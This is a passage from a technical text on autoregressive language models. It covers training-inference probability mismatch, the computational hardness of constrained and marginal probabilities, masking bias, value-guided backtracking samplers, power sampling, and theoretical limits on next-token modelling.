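Reapplying the rule can also give the wrong answer if the scoring model differs slightly from the sampling model, because a small change in the probabilities can change which tokens pass the threshold. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own outputs according to a reward. The sampling software records which tokens it removed at each step, and the training software removes the same ones when it computes probabilities.

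The token sequence must also match. If the scoring software receives plain text and splits it into tokens again, the tokens may differ from those sampled, and the score then belongs to another path in the tree. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recommend passing the token numbers instead of the text.

### The same weights in two programs

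Even with identical weights, settings and tokens, two programs may compute different probabilities. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. When rounding to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) reports that programs for generation and for training add terms in different orders, store intermediate values with different precision, and combine operations differently, which changes where rounding occurs. The result can also depend on how many texts a program processes together, because that number may affect the order of the sums.

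*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives a measured example for Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. The sampling program, which always chose the most likely token, wrote a sentence that began "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training program used the same weights and assigned nearly the same probabilities to most of these tokens. But after "The problem states", it gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break instead of "that". In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gaps in log-probability came close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

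Large gaps are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token. A small rounding difference can change the choice of experts, which then affects all later layers. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap as a difference ε in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They found that ε stayed close to zero for a model without experts, but was usually small and occasionally very large for a mixture-of-experts model, and more so when the two programs chose different experts at more layers.

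The typical size of ε hardly depended on how likely the token was, but its effect on the probability does. If p is the training program's probability for a token, the ratio between the two programs' probabilities is

p + (1 − p) × exp(ε)

For ε = 0.5, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with p = 0.99 and 1.64 for a token with p = 0.01, so the programs disagree most about unlikely tokens. DeepSeek-AI records the experts used during sampling and makes the training program use the same ones, so that the choice of experts doesn't add to the disagreement.

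Small differences between the sampling and training programs' probabilities add up over a long text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats per token between a standard vLLM setup and the training program, for a model with 7 billion weights. By the chain rule, the divergences at each step add up to the divergence for the whole text, so at this rate a text of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 0.8 nats. The sampling program's log-probability for such a text is therefore higher by 0.8 on average, a factor of about 2.2 in probability. This is negligible when comparing texts whose log-probabilities differ by hundreds, but it matters when the ratio between the two programs' probabilities must be close to 1.

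Training methods differ in how much mismatch they tolerate between the sampling program and the training program. In a reinforcement learning experiment from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, a mixture-of-experts model sampled with vLLM improved at first, but then its average reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. When the sampling program matched the training program bit for bit, the reward rose to 0.753. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes texts and learns from the probabilities that a fixed teacher model assigns to its tokens. Their 7-billion-weight student maintained its quality at more than 200 times the standard divergence and failed at about twice that level, while two reinforcement learning methods failed at about 12 and 60 times the standard. A student that already matches its teacher receives no further correction, whichever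 program sampled the texts. In reinforcement learning, rewarded texts keep pushing the weights, and these pushes cancel on average only if the texts come from exactly the distribution that the training program computes.

The bit-for-bit match requires both programs to use the same implementation of the model and to add numbers in a fixed order, whatever else they are processing. These measures slow generation, and engineers have to redo the work for each model and type of processor. They also cannot remove differences the user introduces on purpose, such as storing the sampling program's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

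## Probabilities that stay hard to compute when every string can be scored

An autoregressive model gives the probability of any complete text and the mass of any prefix, each as a product along one path of the tree. But we often want the probability of a set of texts spread across many branches, such as all those that end in a certain word or reach a certain answer. This probability is a sum over paths that can have exponentially many terms, and the next-token probabilities provide no general shortcut for computing it.

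### A formula inside a language model

Take a formula in n variables, and build a model that writes n fair bits followed by "true" or "false", whichever is the formula's value on those bits. The next-token probabilities are easy to compute. For each of the first n positions they are 1/2 and 1/2, and for the last they are 0 and 1, which we find by evaluating the formula. We can therefore score any string in a moment. Yet

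probability that the last token is "true" = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ

This is the #P-hard count that we met earlier in a sampling circuit that returned a formula's truth value and hid the bits. This model writes the bits out, which makes each complete string easy to score, but the texts that end in "true" still lie below as many as 2ⁿ different prefixes. (A softmax never outputs exactly 0. If the wrong truth value has a probability far below 1/2ⁿ, however, we can still recover the count by rounding.)

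*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) uses a variant of this construction. Its model also starts with n fair bits. If the bits satisfy the formula, the text ends there. If not, the model adds one of two further symbols, each with probability 1/2, and then ends the text. The probability that the text has length n is again the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Computing the probability that a model writes a text of a given length is therefore #P-hard, even though the length of a text is easy to check.

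Other simple requirements include this one as a special case. If every word has one syllable, a line of twelve syllables is a text of twelve words, so computing the total probability of lines in a given metre is also #P-hard. Filling a gap between a given beginning and a given ending is as hard, because the end-of-text token at a fixed position is already an ending. The beginning adds no difficulty because we can start the model from it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) mentions the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". Computing it directly means adding up the probabilities of all texts of that length that end in "love".

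These theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every autoregressive model whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute, but a particular model and requirement may be much easier. For instance, if the next token depends only on the last few tokens, many prefixes have the same probabilities for what comes next, so we can merge them by adding up their probabilities. We used this shortcut to count the strings without adjacent ones, where only the last symbol and the remaining length mattered. Pachet and Roy point out that it extends to any requirement that a program with a fixed amount of memory can check, provided that the model also has a fixed amount of memory. The next token in a large language model can depend on the whole prefix, so in general we can't merge prefixes.

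### What sampling can and cannot estimate

We can always estimate an event's probability by running the model many times and measuring how often the event occurs. As with the fractions we estimated to count solutions, this works well only if the probability p is not too small. For p = 3/4, a thousand draws give a relative error of about 2 per cent, however many strings the event contains. For p = 10⁻⁹, an error of 10 per cent takes about 10¹¹ draws, and in a thousand draws the event would almost certainly not occur.

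Even events far more common than this can have probabilities that are hard to estimate. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 texts met the requirement. The estimated probability of 0.0006 has a relative standard error of about 40 per cent, and reducing that error to 10 per cent would take roughly 170,000 texts.

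When we counted solutions, we avoided this problem by writing a tiny probability as a product of larger fractions, which we estimated using samples from each restricted instance. A language model lets us fix the beginning of a text, but here we would need to sample finished texts with a given property, which is the problem we are trying to solve. No other efficient method can work for every model unless NP has efficient randomised algorithms, because such a method could also approximate the number of satisfying assignments of any formula.

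### One string with several tokenizations

The model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, so the probability of a string of characters is the sum over all the ways to split it into tokens. In the earlier example, "It rained." had probability 0.002 when "rained" was a single token. If the model can also produce the text with "rain" and "ed" as separate tokens, with probability 0.0001, and there are no other tokenizations, the total is 0.0021. The probability of one tokenization is a lower bound on this total, and a close one if the model nearly always splits the text in the same way.

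The number of tokenizations can grow exponentially with the length of the string. With only the tokens "a" and "aa", a string of 100 a's has about 5.7 × 10²⁰ tokenizations. The count follows the same recurrence as the number of binary strings without adjacent 1s, because the first token covers either one letter or two. Adding up the tokenizations' probabilities is harder than counting them, since the probability of the next token may depend on how the preceding text was split.

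We can use this dependence to encode the number of satisfying assignments of the formula in the probability of a single string. For each of the n variables, let the model write "aa" either as one token, which sets the variable to true, or as two tokens, which set it to false, with probability 1/2 each. It then writes "t" if the resulting assignment satisfies the formula and "f" if it does not. Every output starts with the same 2n letters, so the probability of the string that ends in "t" is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Computing the exact probability of a character string is therefore #P-hard in general.

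### An answer after hidden reasoning

Many language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may see only the answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all possible chains:

P(answer given question) = Σ P(chain given question) × P(answer given question and chain)

The formula model is also an example of this, with the bits as the reasoning and the truth value as the answer. Scoring the answer after one chain gives only one value of the second factor, which may be far from the average. For example, the model might give an answer probability 0.9 after half of its chains and 0.1 after the other half, so the answer's total probability is 0.5.

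If we have access to the model's probabilities, we can draw chains at random and average the probability of the answer after each, instead of counting how often the answer appears. This average has the right expected value and a smaller variance than the count, because it avoids the randomness of drawing the answer. The method still fails if most of the answer's probability comes from rare chains. Suppose that one chain in a million gives the answer probability 0.9 and all others give it 10⁻¹². The true probability is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, but a sample of a thousand chains would miss the rare kind 99.9 per cent of the time and give an estimate of 10⁻¹², too low by a factor of about 900,000.

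### The most probable text

Finding the most probable text means taking a maximum over paths instead of a sum. Choosing the most likely token at every step can miss it. Suppose a text starts with A, with probability 0.6, or with B, with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B only one. Choosing step by step produces a text that starts with A and has probability 0.06, while the text that starts with B has probability 0.4.

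Pachet and Roy prove that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, using the same construction as for lengths. Each assignment that satisfies the formula gives one text with probability 1/2ⁿ, while every other assignment splits that probability equally between two texts. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the most probable text must therefore contain one. Scoring still helps us check a proposed text. Deciding whether some text of length n has at least a given probability is therefore in NP, because a single such text proves that the answer is yes.

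### The bias of masking forbidden tokens

Suppose we want a language model to generate only texts that satisfy some constraint. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint. We set the probability of every forbidden text to zero and divide the other probabilities by Z, the total probability of the permitted texts. This leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted texts unchanged. Among all distributions that satisfy the constraint, the conditioned distribution has the smallest KL divergence to the original model.

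A common shortcut is to remove the forbidden tokens at each step and rescale the remaining probabilities. Every output then satisfies the constraint, but the distribution is wrong because the early tokens are chosen without accounting for what becomes forbidden later. This invented example, adapted from Kim and colleagues, forbids the word "malaria". The model starts with "Mosquitoes spread" or "Insects spread", with probability 1/2 each.

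| Text | Original model | Conditioned on the constraint | Masking at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes spread malaria | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mosquitoes spread dengue | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Insects spread malaria | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Insects spread pollen | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The sentence about pollen is nine times as likely as the one about dengue, and that ratio should not change. With masking, half of the texts still start with "Mosquitoes spread", and all of these end in "dengue" because no other ending is allowed. The dengue sentence therefore has probability 1/2 instead of 1/10, which is five times too high. If a text consists of ten independent sentences like this, masking makes the version with dengue in all ten about ten million (5¹⁰) times too likely.

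The story without the letter "e" shows this bias. In one of the masked texts that Rohatgi and colleagues print, someone wants to buy "two hamburgars". Once the model had written "hamburg", the mask blocked the usual ending, and the model could not go back and choose a different food.

Requiring a word causes a similar problem. We could forbid the end-of-text token until the word "good" has appeared, but a model that started on an unrelated topic would then have to keep writing until the word came up by chance. Kim and colleagues expected such texts to be too long, and one of their experiments confirmed that this method approximates the conditioned distribution poorly.

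Rejection sampling avoids the bias. We draw complete texts from the original model and keep the first one that satisfies the constraint, which takes 1/Z attempts on average. In the malaria example that is two attempts, but for the story without "e" it is about 1,700. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by training a second model to imitate the conditioned distribution and applying rejection sampling to its texts. Let g be the conditioned distribution, a′ the second model, and g′ the distribution of its accepted texts. They prove that

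KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) + ln( 1 / acceptance rate )

The first term on the right measures the remaining bias, and the second measures the need for repeated attempts. In the example, the original model has a bias of 0 and a second term of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The masked model never needs a second attempt, so its second term is 0, but its bias is 0.37 nats. Since neither term can be negative, the left-hand side is an upper bound on each, and training the second model to reduce it lowers that bound.

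### The value function as a count

A constraint gives each text a weight of 0 or 1. More generally, we can give each text y any nonnegative weight τ(y), multiply the model's probabilities by these weights, and renormalise. The result is a tilted distribution:

P*(y) = P(y) × τ(y) / Z

Tilted distributions also arise in reinforcement learning. Suppose we want to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best distribution is then the tilted one with τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward.

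The value function V(v) is the average weight of a finished text when the model completes the prefix v. Multiplying it by the probability of the prefix gives the total weight of all texts below v, which is the subtree mass of the tilted distribution. The value function therefore plays the part of the counter. If we can compute it, we can draw from the tilted distribution one token at a time:

P*(token given v) = P(token given v) × V(v followed by token) / V(v)

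In the malaria example, V is 0.1 after "Mosquitoes spread", 0.9 after "Insects spread" and 0.5 for the empty prefix. The first step should therefore choose "Mosquitoes spread" with probability 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.1, as in the table. Masking amounts to setting V to 1 for every prefix that has not yet broken the constraint.

Knowing the values can save an exponential amount of work. Suppose that a constraint rules out half of the tokens at each of 100 steps. Generating complete texts and rejecting those that violate the constraint takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. With the value function, we can reject single tokens instead, which takes about two attempts per step. But the values themselves can be hard to compute. In the formula model, the value of the empty prefix is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it amounts to counting those assignments.

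The values are meant for sampling, and always keeping the prefixes with the highest values can give poor results even if the values are exact. An example adapted from Rohatgi and colleagues uses strings of 20 fair bits. A string that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1/512 after a 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-value prefixes at each length. If that number is 512 or less, it discards every string that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. A sampler for the tilted distribution starts with 0 a third of the time, and whenever it does, it obtains a reward of 1.

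### Learning the values

We can rarely compute the value function exactly, so it is common to train a network to estimate it. The model generates many texts, a program computes their weights, and the network learns to predict a finished text's weight from its prefix. This network is a kind of process verifier, a program that evaluates unfinished work.

Small errors in these estimates compound with length, as we saw in a simplified version of an example by Rohatgi and colleagues. In their full version, the model chooses uniformly among a, b and c, and the constraint forbids c, so a permitted prefix with k letters remaining has a true value of (2/3)ᵏ. They trained small networks to learn these values for strings of 5 to 10 letters. Sampling one token at a time with the learned values gave a larger KL divergence from the target than sampling with backtracking, and the gap widened as the strings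 became longer.

The errors compound because the estimates for neighbouring prefixes may be inconsistent with each other. If the learned values are exact for some other set of weights, the one-way method samples exactly from the distribution tilted by those weights, and its error does not grow with the length.

### A sampler that can backtrack

To limit the damage, Rohatgi and colleagues adapted Sinclair and Jerrum's walk on the prefix tree. They call their sampler VGB, for value-guided sampling with backtracking. Write V̂ for the estimated values. At a prefix v, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2, and otherwise chooses a neighbouring prefix with probability proportional to

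- V̂(v) for removing the last token
- P(token given v) × V̂(v followed by token) for adding a token

We get these edge weights by taking those of the original walk, with P(v) × V̂(v) as the estimated mass of v, and dividing them all by P(v). At complete texts the walk uses the true weights τ(y), so in the long run it again visits those texts in the right proportions.

We can try this on the malaria example with the uninformative values that correspond to masking. Ignoring pauses, the walk continues from "Mosquitoes spread" to "dengue" with probability 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, and otherwise returns to the start. From "Insects spread" it continues to "pollen" with probability 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. If we wait a long time and then check the walk when it is at a complete text, we see "dengue" a tenth of the time, which is correct. To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues instead stop at the first complete text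 in their experiments. That gives "dengue" with probability 0.16, which is slightly biased but much closer to 0.10 than the 0.50 from masking.

If every estimate is within a factor 1 + ε of the true value, and we know the exact weights of complete texts, the walk needs about

n² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors, for texts of n tokens. If it is then at a complete text, the distribution of that text is within total variation distance δ of the target. Otherwise we run it again, which happens on the order of n times, so the total is about n³ steps. Making the walk pause for longer at complete texts reduces the total to about n², which nearly matches the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues.

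A learned value function is unlikely to be accurate for every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues prove a second theorem for estimates that are accurate on average over prefixes from the target distribution, with the error measured as a ratio in both directions. The walk then needs many more steps, on the order of n⁵, and the guarantee is much weaker. For texts of 32 tokens, with ε = 0.1, the walk produces texts covering at least 90 per cent of the target distribution, each with at least 1/18,600 of its target probability. This is useful if we can check answers, because we can generate many texts and keep a good one, but it does not ensure that the samples follow the target distribution closely.

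Ordinary training may not meet even this weaker condition. It minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual weights, averaged over texts from the original model. That average can be small even when the estimates are useless. Suppose that only one string of n bits has a nonzero weight. Estimating zero for every prefix of up to n/2 bits gives an error of at most 1/2^(n/2), but is no better than guessing for finding the string. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that small relative errors are not enough if they are small only on average over the original model's texts. The target may concentrate on prefixes that the original model very rarely writes, and errors on these prefixes barely affect the average.

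### Brackets and test cases

In one of their experiments, they trained a transformer on strings of 32 correctly nested brackets, 80 per cent square and 20 per cent round, and then asked it to complete a string whose first 16 brackets were all round. The model had seen few such strings, and only 2.8 per cent of its completions were correct. They trained a value function on 10,000 of these completions and compared several ways to use it, generating 3,000 completions with each method. At this stage none of the samplers could check whether a finished string was correct.

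| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| One token at a time with learned values | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Random choice among 32 blocks of 8 tokens, weighted by value | 69.3% | 132 | 544 |
| Backtracking walk | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| Backtracking walk with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

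Choosing the best candidate gave the highest accuracy but produced few different strings. The backtracking walk combined high accuracy with nearly the greatest variety, though it took 23 times as many steps as the one-way method. Only a random choice among 32 blocks of 4 tokens produced more different correct strings (140), but 64.5 per cent of its completions were correct. The version with momentum, which adapts the refinement by Hayes and Sinclair, tends to keep moving in the same direction and needs a fifth as many steps as the basic walk.

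High accuracy and variety do not guarantee the right distribution, so a second comparison measured how often each position held an opening bracket. This time the samplers could check finished strings. Over 12 unusual beginnings, the total error in these frequencies averaged 0.25 for the backtracking walk and 0.39 for the one-way method, and the walk had the smaller error in every case. The version with momentum was faster, but its error was about as large as the one-way method's. Rejection sampling from the original model is exact and took about 600 steps on average, compared with about 420 for the walk. Backtracking therefore saves only about a third of the steps when the model satisfies the constraint between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, as it did here.

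In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. Both methods could again check the finished text, and Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 valid test cases from each with samples from the correct distribution. The error in the distribution of list lengths was about 70 for the backtracking walk and 92 for the one-way method, with standard errors of 8 and 7. The difference is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for a real difference is moderate. The methods did not differ clearly in the types of object in the lists or in the share of distinct test cases, which was 37 per cent for both.

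In this task, the benefit of backtracking also depended on the input to the value network. When the network received the language model's internal values averaged over the whole unfinished text, the walk was more accurate than the one-way method. When it received only the values at the last token, the advantage disappeared, possibly because those values mainly reflect recent tokens and so provide little evidence about earlier mistakes.

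The walk can also help without a trained network. For the story without the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues gave each permitted prefix the value αᵏ, where k is the number of tokens still to come and α is a guess at the probability that the model's next token avoids the letter. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.5. Over a broad part of this range, a second language model rated the resulting texts more coherent than those from masking, and a larger version of Qwen gave them higher log-probabilities.

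### Sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature sharpens a model's distribution one step at a time. Power sampling sharpens whole texts instead, by drawing each text y with probability proportional to P(y)^α for some α greater than 1. The two methods differ even when the temperature is 1/α. In the example with the starts A and B, α = 2 gives the following results:

| First token | Original model | Temperature 1/2 at each step | Squared probabilities of whole texts |
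|---|---|---|---|
| A (ten possible endings) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| B (one possible ending) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

Lowering the temperature makes A more likely at the first step because A is already the likelier token. But power sampling makes B more likely than A. The ten texts that start with A have probability 0.06 each, so their squared probabilities add up to 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, while the single text that starts with B contributes 0.4² = 0.16. Power sampling favours beginnings that lead to a few likely texts over beginnings whose probability is spread across many unlikely ones. A rule that uses only the next token's probability cannot account for this difference.

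The power distribution is a tilted distribution with weight τ(y) = P(y)^(α−1). We can compute this weight for any finished text, because the model can score it. The value of a prefix is the average weight of its completions, which is 0.06 after A and 0.4 after B when α = 2. Multiplying these values by the original probabilities of A and B gives 0.036 and 0.16 again. For long texts we would have to estimate such averages, and a few unusually likely completions can dominate them.

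We can also sample from the power distribution without estimating any values. Start with a text from the model, choose a position at random, and let the model rewrite everything after it. Accept the new text with probability

min( 1, (P(new text) / P(old text))^(α−1) )

and otherwise keep the old one. This is a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard kind of random walk that needs only ratios of probabilities, so Z cancels. With α = 2, it always accepts a move from a text that starts with A to the one that starts with B, and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. Repeated for long enough, these steps produce the shares in the last column of the table.

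The number of steps can be very large. Kim and colleagues tried a related Metropolis–Hastings method for constrained texts, proposing a complete new text at each step, and found that it converged too slowly to be practical. For power sampling, a small change to Pachet and Roy's construction shows that no method can be fast for every model unless NP has efficient randomised algorithms. In the changed version, after an assignment that does not satisfy the formula, the model writes n + 10 further random bits instead of one extra symbol. This splits the probability of that assignment among 2ⁿ⁺¹⁰ texts. When we square the probabilities, these texts together have 1/2ⁿ⁺¹⁰ of the weight of one satisfying assignment. At most 2ⁿ assignments fail to satisfy the formula, so their combined weight is less than a thousandth of the weight of one satisfying assignment. If the formula has a satisfying assignment,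 more than 99.9 per cent of draws from the squared distribution therefore contain one, although the original model might take 2ⁿ attempts to write one.

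## Which distributions can be written as efficient next-token probabilities

By the chain rule, every distribution over texts has next-token probabilities, but a program may not be able to compute them in a reasonable time. Under standard assumptions, no efficient program can compute them for some distributions, even when it is easy to draw a text and to score a complete one.

### A product followed by its factors

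A program can generate texts such as "8633 = 89 × 97" by choosing two random primes of a given length, multiplying them, and printing the product before the factors. This is easy even for primes with hundreds of digits. It is also easy to score a complete text by checking that both factors are primes of the given length and that the multiplication is right. Every text that passes has the same probability, one over the square of the number of primes of that length.

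A model that writes from left to right has to print the product before its factors. After "8633 =" it must continue with 89 or 97, so it has to factor 8633. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for factoring the product of two large random primes on an ordinary computer. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" and notes that autoregressive models will fail on such prompts once the numbers are large enough. Being able to score complete texts doesn't help, because the model needs the subtree masses of unfinished texts such as "8633 = 8".

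If the factors come first, as in "89 × 97 = 8633", we don't need to factor anything, and each correct digit of the product has probability 1. The probability of the next digit of a prime is the share of primes starting with the digits so far that continue with that digit. We can estimate this share by testing random completions for primality, since about one in 355 numbers of 512 bits is prime. When only a few digits remain, we can test every completion.

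*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) extends the example to any one-way function. Such a function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with that value. Let x be n fair bits. If we write x and then f(x), the first n chain-rule factors are 1/2 and the rest are 0 or 1. If we write f(x) first, each string f(x), x still has probability 1/2ⁿ, but generating x from f(x) requires inverting f.

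We can also bound the error. Suppose an efficient program writes f(x) and then x one bit at a time, remembers only what it has written, and has a KL divergence of K nats from the target. We give it y = f(x) as its first bits and let it write n more, x′. In the target, f(x′) always equals y. If this holds for the program with probability p, then K is at least ln(1/p), so p is at least exp(−K). If K were at most ln n, the program would invert f at least once in n attempts on average, which a one-way function rules out. For large n, every efficient program of this kind must therefore have a divergence above ln n.

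### Easy weights, hard next-token probabilities

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) started from distributions specified by weights. In their example, a string has a positive weight only if it encodes a logical formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. Such a string of length m has weight (1/3)^(m+1). This weight is easy to compute because we only have to evaluate the formula on the assignment.

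Computing the next-symbol probabilities is hard. Take a formula φ in n variables with N satisfying assignments, and add a new first variable z to form

φ′ = (not z) or φ

If z is 0, all 2ⁿ assignments to the other variables satisfy φ′, and if z is 1, only N of them do. These assignments all have the same length and therefore the same weight, so

P(next symbol is 1, given the prefix φ′) = N / (N + 2ⁿ)

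For the small formula with three satisfying assignments out of four, this probability is 3/7. The probability is positive exactly when φ has a satisfying assignment, so a program that computes it can decide satisfiability.

The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve when given an extra string of polynomial length that may depend only on the input's length. This string corresponds to a network's trained weights. The definition allows any amount of computation for finding the string, so the theorem holds however much data and computing power go into training. A model can avoid the theorem's limit if its size grows faster than any polynomial, for instance by storing all the answers in a table.

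The difficulty remains even if we only approximate the probabilities. Suppose we give each non-satisfying assignment 4⁻ⁿ times the weight of a satisfying one, instead of zero. The probability above is then about 4⁻ⁿ if φ has no satisfying assignment, and at least about 2⁻ⁿ if it has one. For large n, any estimate correct within a constant factor distinguishes the two cases. Lin and colleagues proved that for some distributions in which every string has positive weight, no efficient program, even a randomized one, can produce such estimates.

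The weights (1/3)^(m+1) are also the probabilities of a tiny language model that writes 0, 1 or the end token with probability 1/3 each. The distribution is therefore this model conditioned on the text being a formula followed by a satisfying assignment. Kim and colleagues proved a theorem of this form. If P and NP are different, some polynomial-time autoregressive model, conditioned on some polynomial-time constraint, has a distribution that no polynomial-time autoregressive model can match exactly. Their assumption is weaker because they consider a single program for all lengths, without an extra string for each length. Under this assumption, training alone cannot always produce the conditioned model exactly, but the theorem does not rule out good approximations, and many simple constraints may have an exact solution.

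Rejection sampling makes it easy to draw from this distribution, because running the tiny model until it writes a permitted string takes a constant number of attempts on average. Nearly all the draws are short, since the tiny model writes 50 or more symbols with probability (2/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.6 in a billion. A learned model could therefore mishandle every long formula and still be very close to the target in total variation. The theorem matters if we choose the prefix ourselves and use a long formula as the prompt. But with a one-way function, the model fails on typical draws, which let us derive a lower bound on the KL divergence.

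Lin and colleagues also tested whether weights for whole strings improve models of ordinary text. In pilot experiments, models that used only these weights predicted text worse than comparable autoregressive models. Multiplying an autoregressive model's probability by a learned weight for the whole string gave a small but statistically significant improvement, with two kinds of network and three collections of text. The models that used only weights may have done worse because of their training method, which has to avoid computing Z, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the theoretical limit matters for ordinary text.

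### Drawing a token without its probability

A generator can draw the next token without computing its probability. Arnon and colleagues study *sequential samplers*, which only have to draw tokens. A sequential sampler is a series of efficient randomised circuits, one for each position, that each read the prefix and draw a token. As we saw earlier, the token's probability can still be #P-hard to compute. Sequential samplers therefore cover more distributions than the models of Lin and colleagues, which must output the probabilities. The lower bound for one-way functions applies to both.

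To describe which distributions have a sequential sampler, Arnon and colleagues compare two kinds of entropy. The entropy of a distribution is the average number of bits needed to encode a draw from it. Its *next-block pseudoentropy* measures how unpredictable the text appears to an efficient observer who sees the true prefix at each position. To define it, we replace the next token with a substitute that no efficient circuit can distinguish from the real token, even with the prefix in view. The pseudoentropy is the largest total entropy, summed over all positions, that such substitutes can have. The difference between it and the true entropy is the pseudoentropy gap. A distribution has an efficient sequential sampler with a small KL divergence exactly when this gap is small. (The equivalence follows from work by Vadhan and Zheng in 2012, and Arnon and colleagues give it a precise quantitative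 form.)

A pseudorandom generator has a large gap between pseudoentropy and true entropy. It stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from fair coin tosses. Suppose it turns 128 bits into 1,000, and different seeds give different strings. The true entropy is 128 bits, but the pseudoentropy is about 1,000 bits because each new bit looks like a fair coin toss to an efficient observer. The gap is 872 bits, or 604 nats, which is also the KL divergence we get if we model the string as 1,000 fair coin tosses. Changing the order of the bits doesn't reduce the gap, because they look like coin tosses in any fixed order.

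Yet no efficient test can distinguish coin tosses from a pseudorandom generator's outputs, so a large divergence does not always mean a visible failure. With a one-way function the failure is easy to see, because anyone can compute f(x′) and compare it with y. A pseudorandom generator also rules out an efficient evaluator of any kind, because an evaluator would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings by giving the outputs positive probability and nearly all random strings probability zero.

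The generator can still produce each token efficiently because it stores the seed. Arnon and colleagues also consider samplers that pass k private bits from one step to the next. They prove that a sampler without private bits can imitate these, with computation that grows roughly as 2ᵏ. At each position, the new sampler simulates the old one many times, keeps the private states that are consistent with the visible prefix, and continues from one of them. This is feasible for 10 bits, which have 1,024 possible states, but not for a 128-bit seed. A transformer also stores intermediate values during generation, but these are not private state, because the software can recompute them from the prefix.

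### Inserting tokens out of order

An *insertional sampler* can add each new token anywhere in the text, so it can write x first and then insert f(x) in front of it. Arnon and colleagues also construct a pseudorandom generator that such a sampler can run without private bits. The sampler writes t groups of t random bits, uses the parity of each group (whether its number of ones is odd) as one bit of a seed, and appends the output of an ordinary pseudorandom generator for that seed. It then inserts a random bit immediately before or after each bit in the groups. If a pair reads 01 or 10, a reader can't tell which bit came first, so a group's parity is hidden unless all t of its pairs have equal bits, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵗ.

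This freedom makes a string's probability harder to compute, because many different series of insertions can produce the same string, and their probabilities must be summed. For the pseudorandom generator just described, computing that sum efficiently would break the generator's security.

Experiments on puzzles suggest that order also matters in practice. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which fill in hidden positions gradually and can start with the easy ones. These models solved 100 per cent of Sudoku puzzles and 91.5 per cent of Countdown arithmetic puzzles, compared with 20.7 and 45.8 per cent for autoregressive models. But the theorems above concern growing lengths and don't apply to a puzzle of fixed size. On a path-finding task, small autoregressive models barely beat random guessing on the hard steps. Models with up to 1.5 billion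 weights did not solve every case either, but a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights did. A suitable left-to-right model therefore existed, and the smaller ones had failed to learn it from the available data.

### Circuits of OR gates

In the product example, we could score complete texts, but Kearns and colleagues describe a simple family of distributions for which even this is hard. Each distribution comes from a circuit that feeds fair random bits into a row of OR gates and returns their outputs. An OR gate returns 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Several gates may share an input, so their outputs can depend on each other. Drawing a string takes one pass through the circuit, but computing a string's exact probability is #P-hard once gates may have three inputs.

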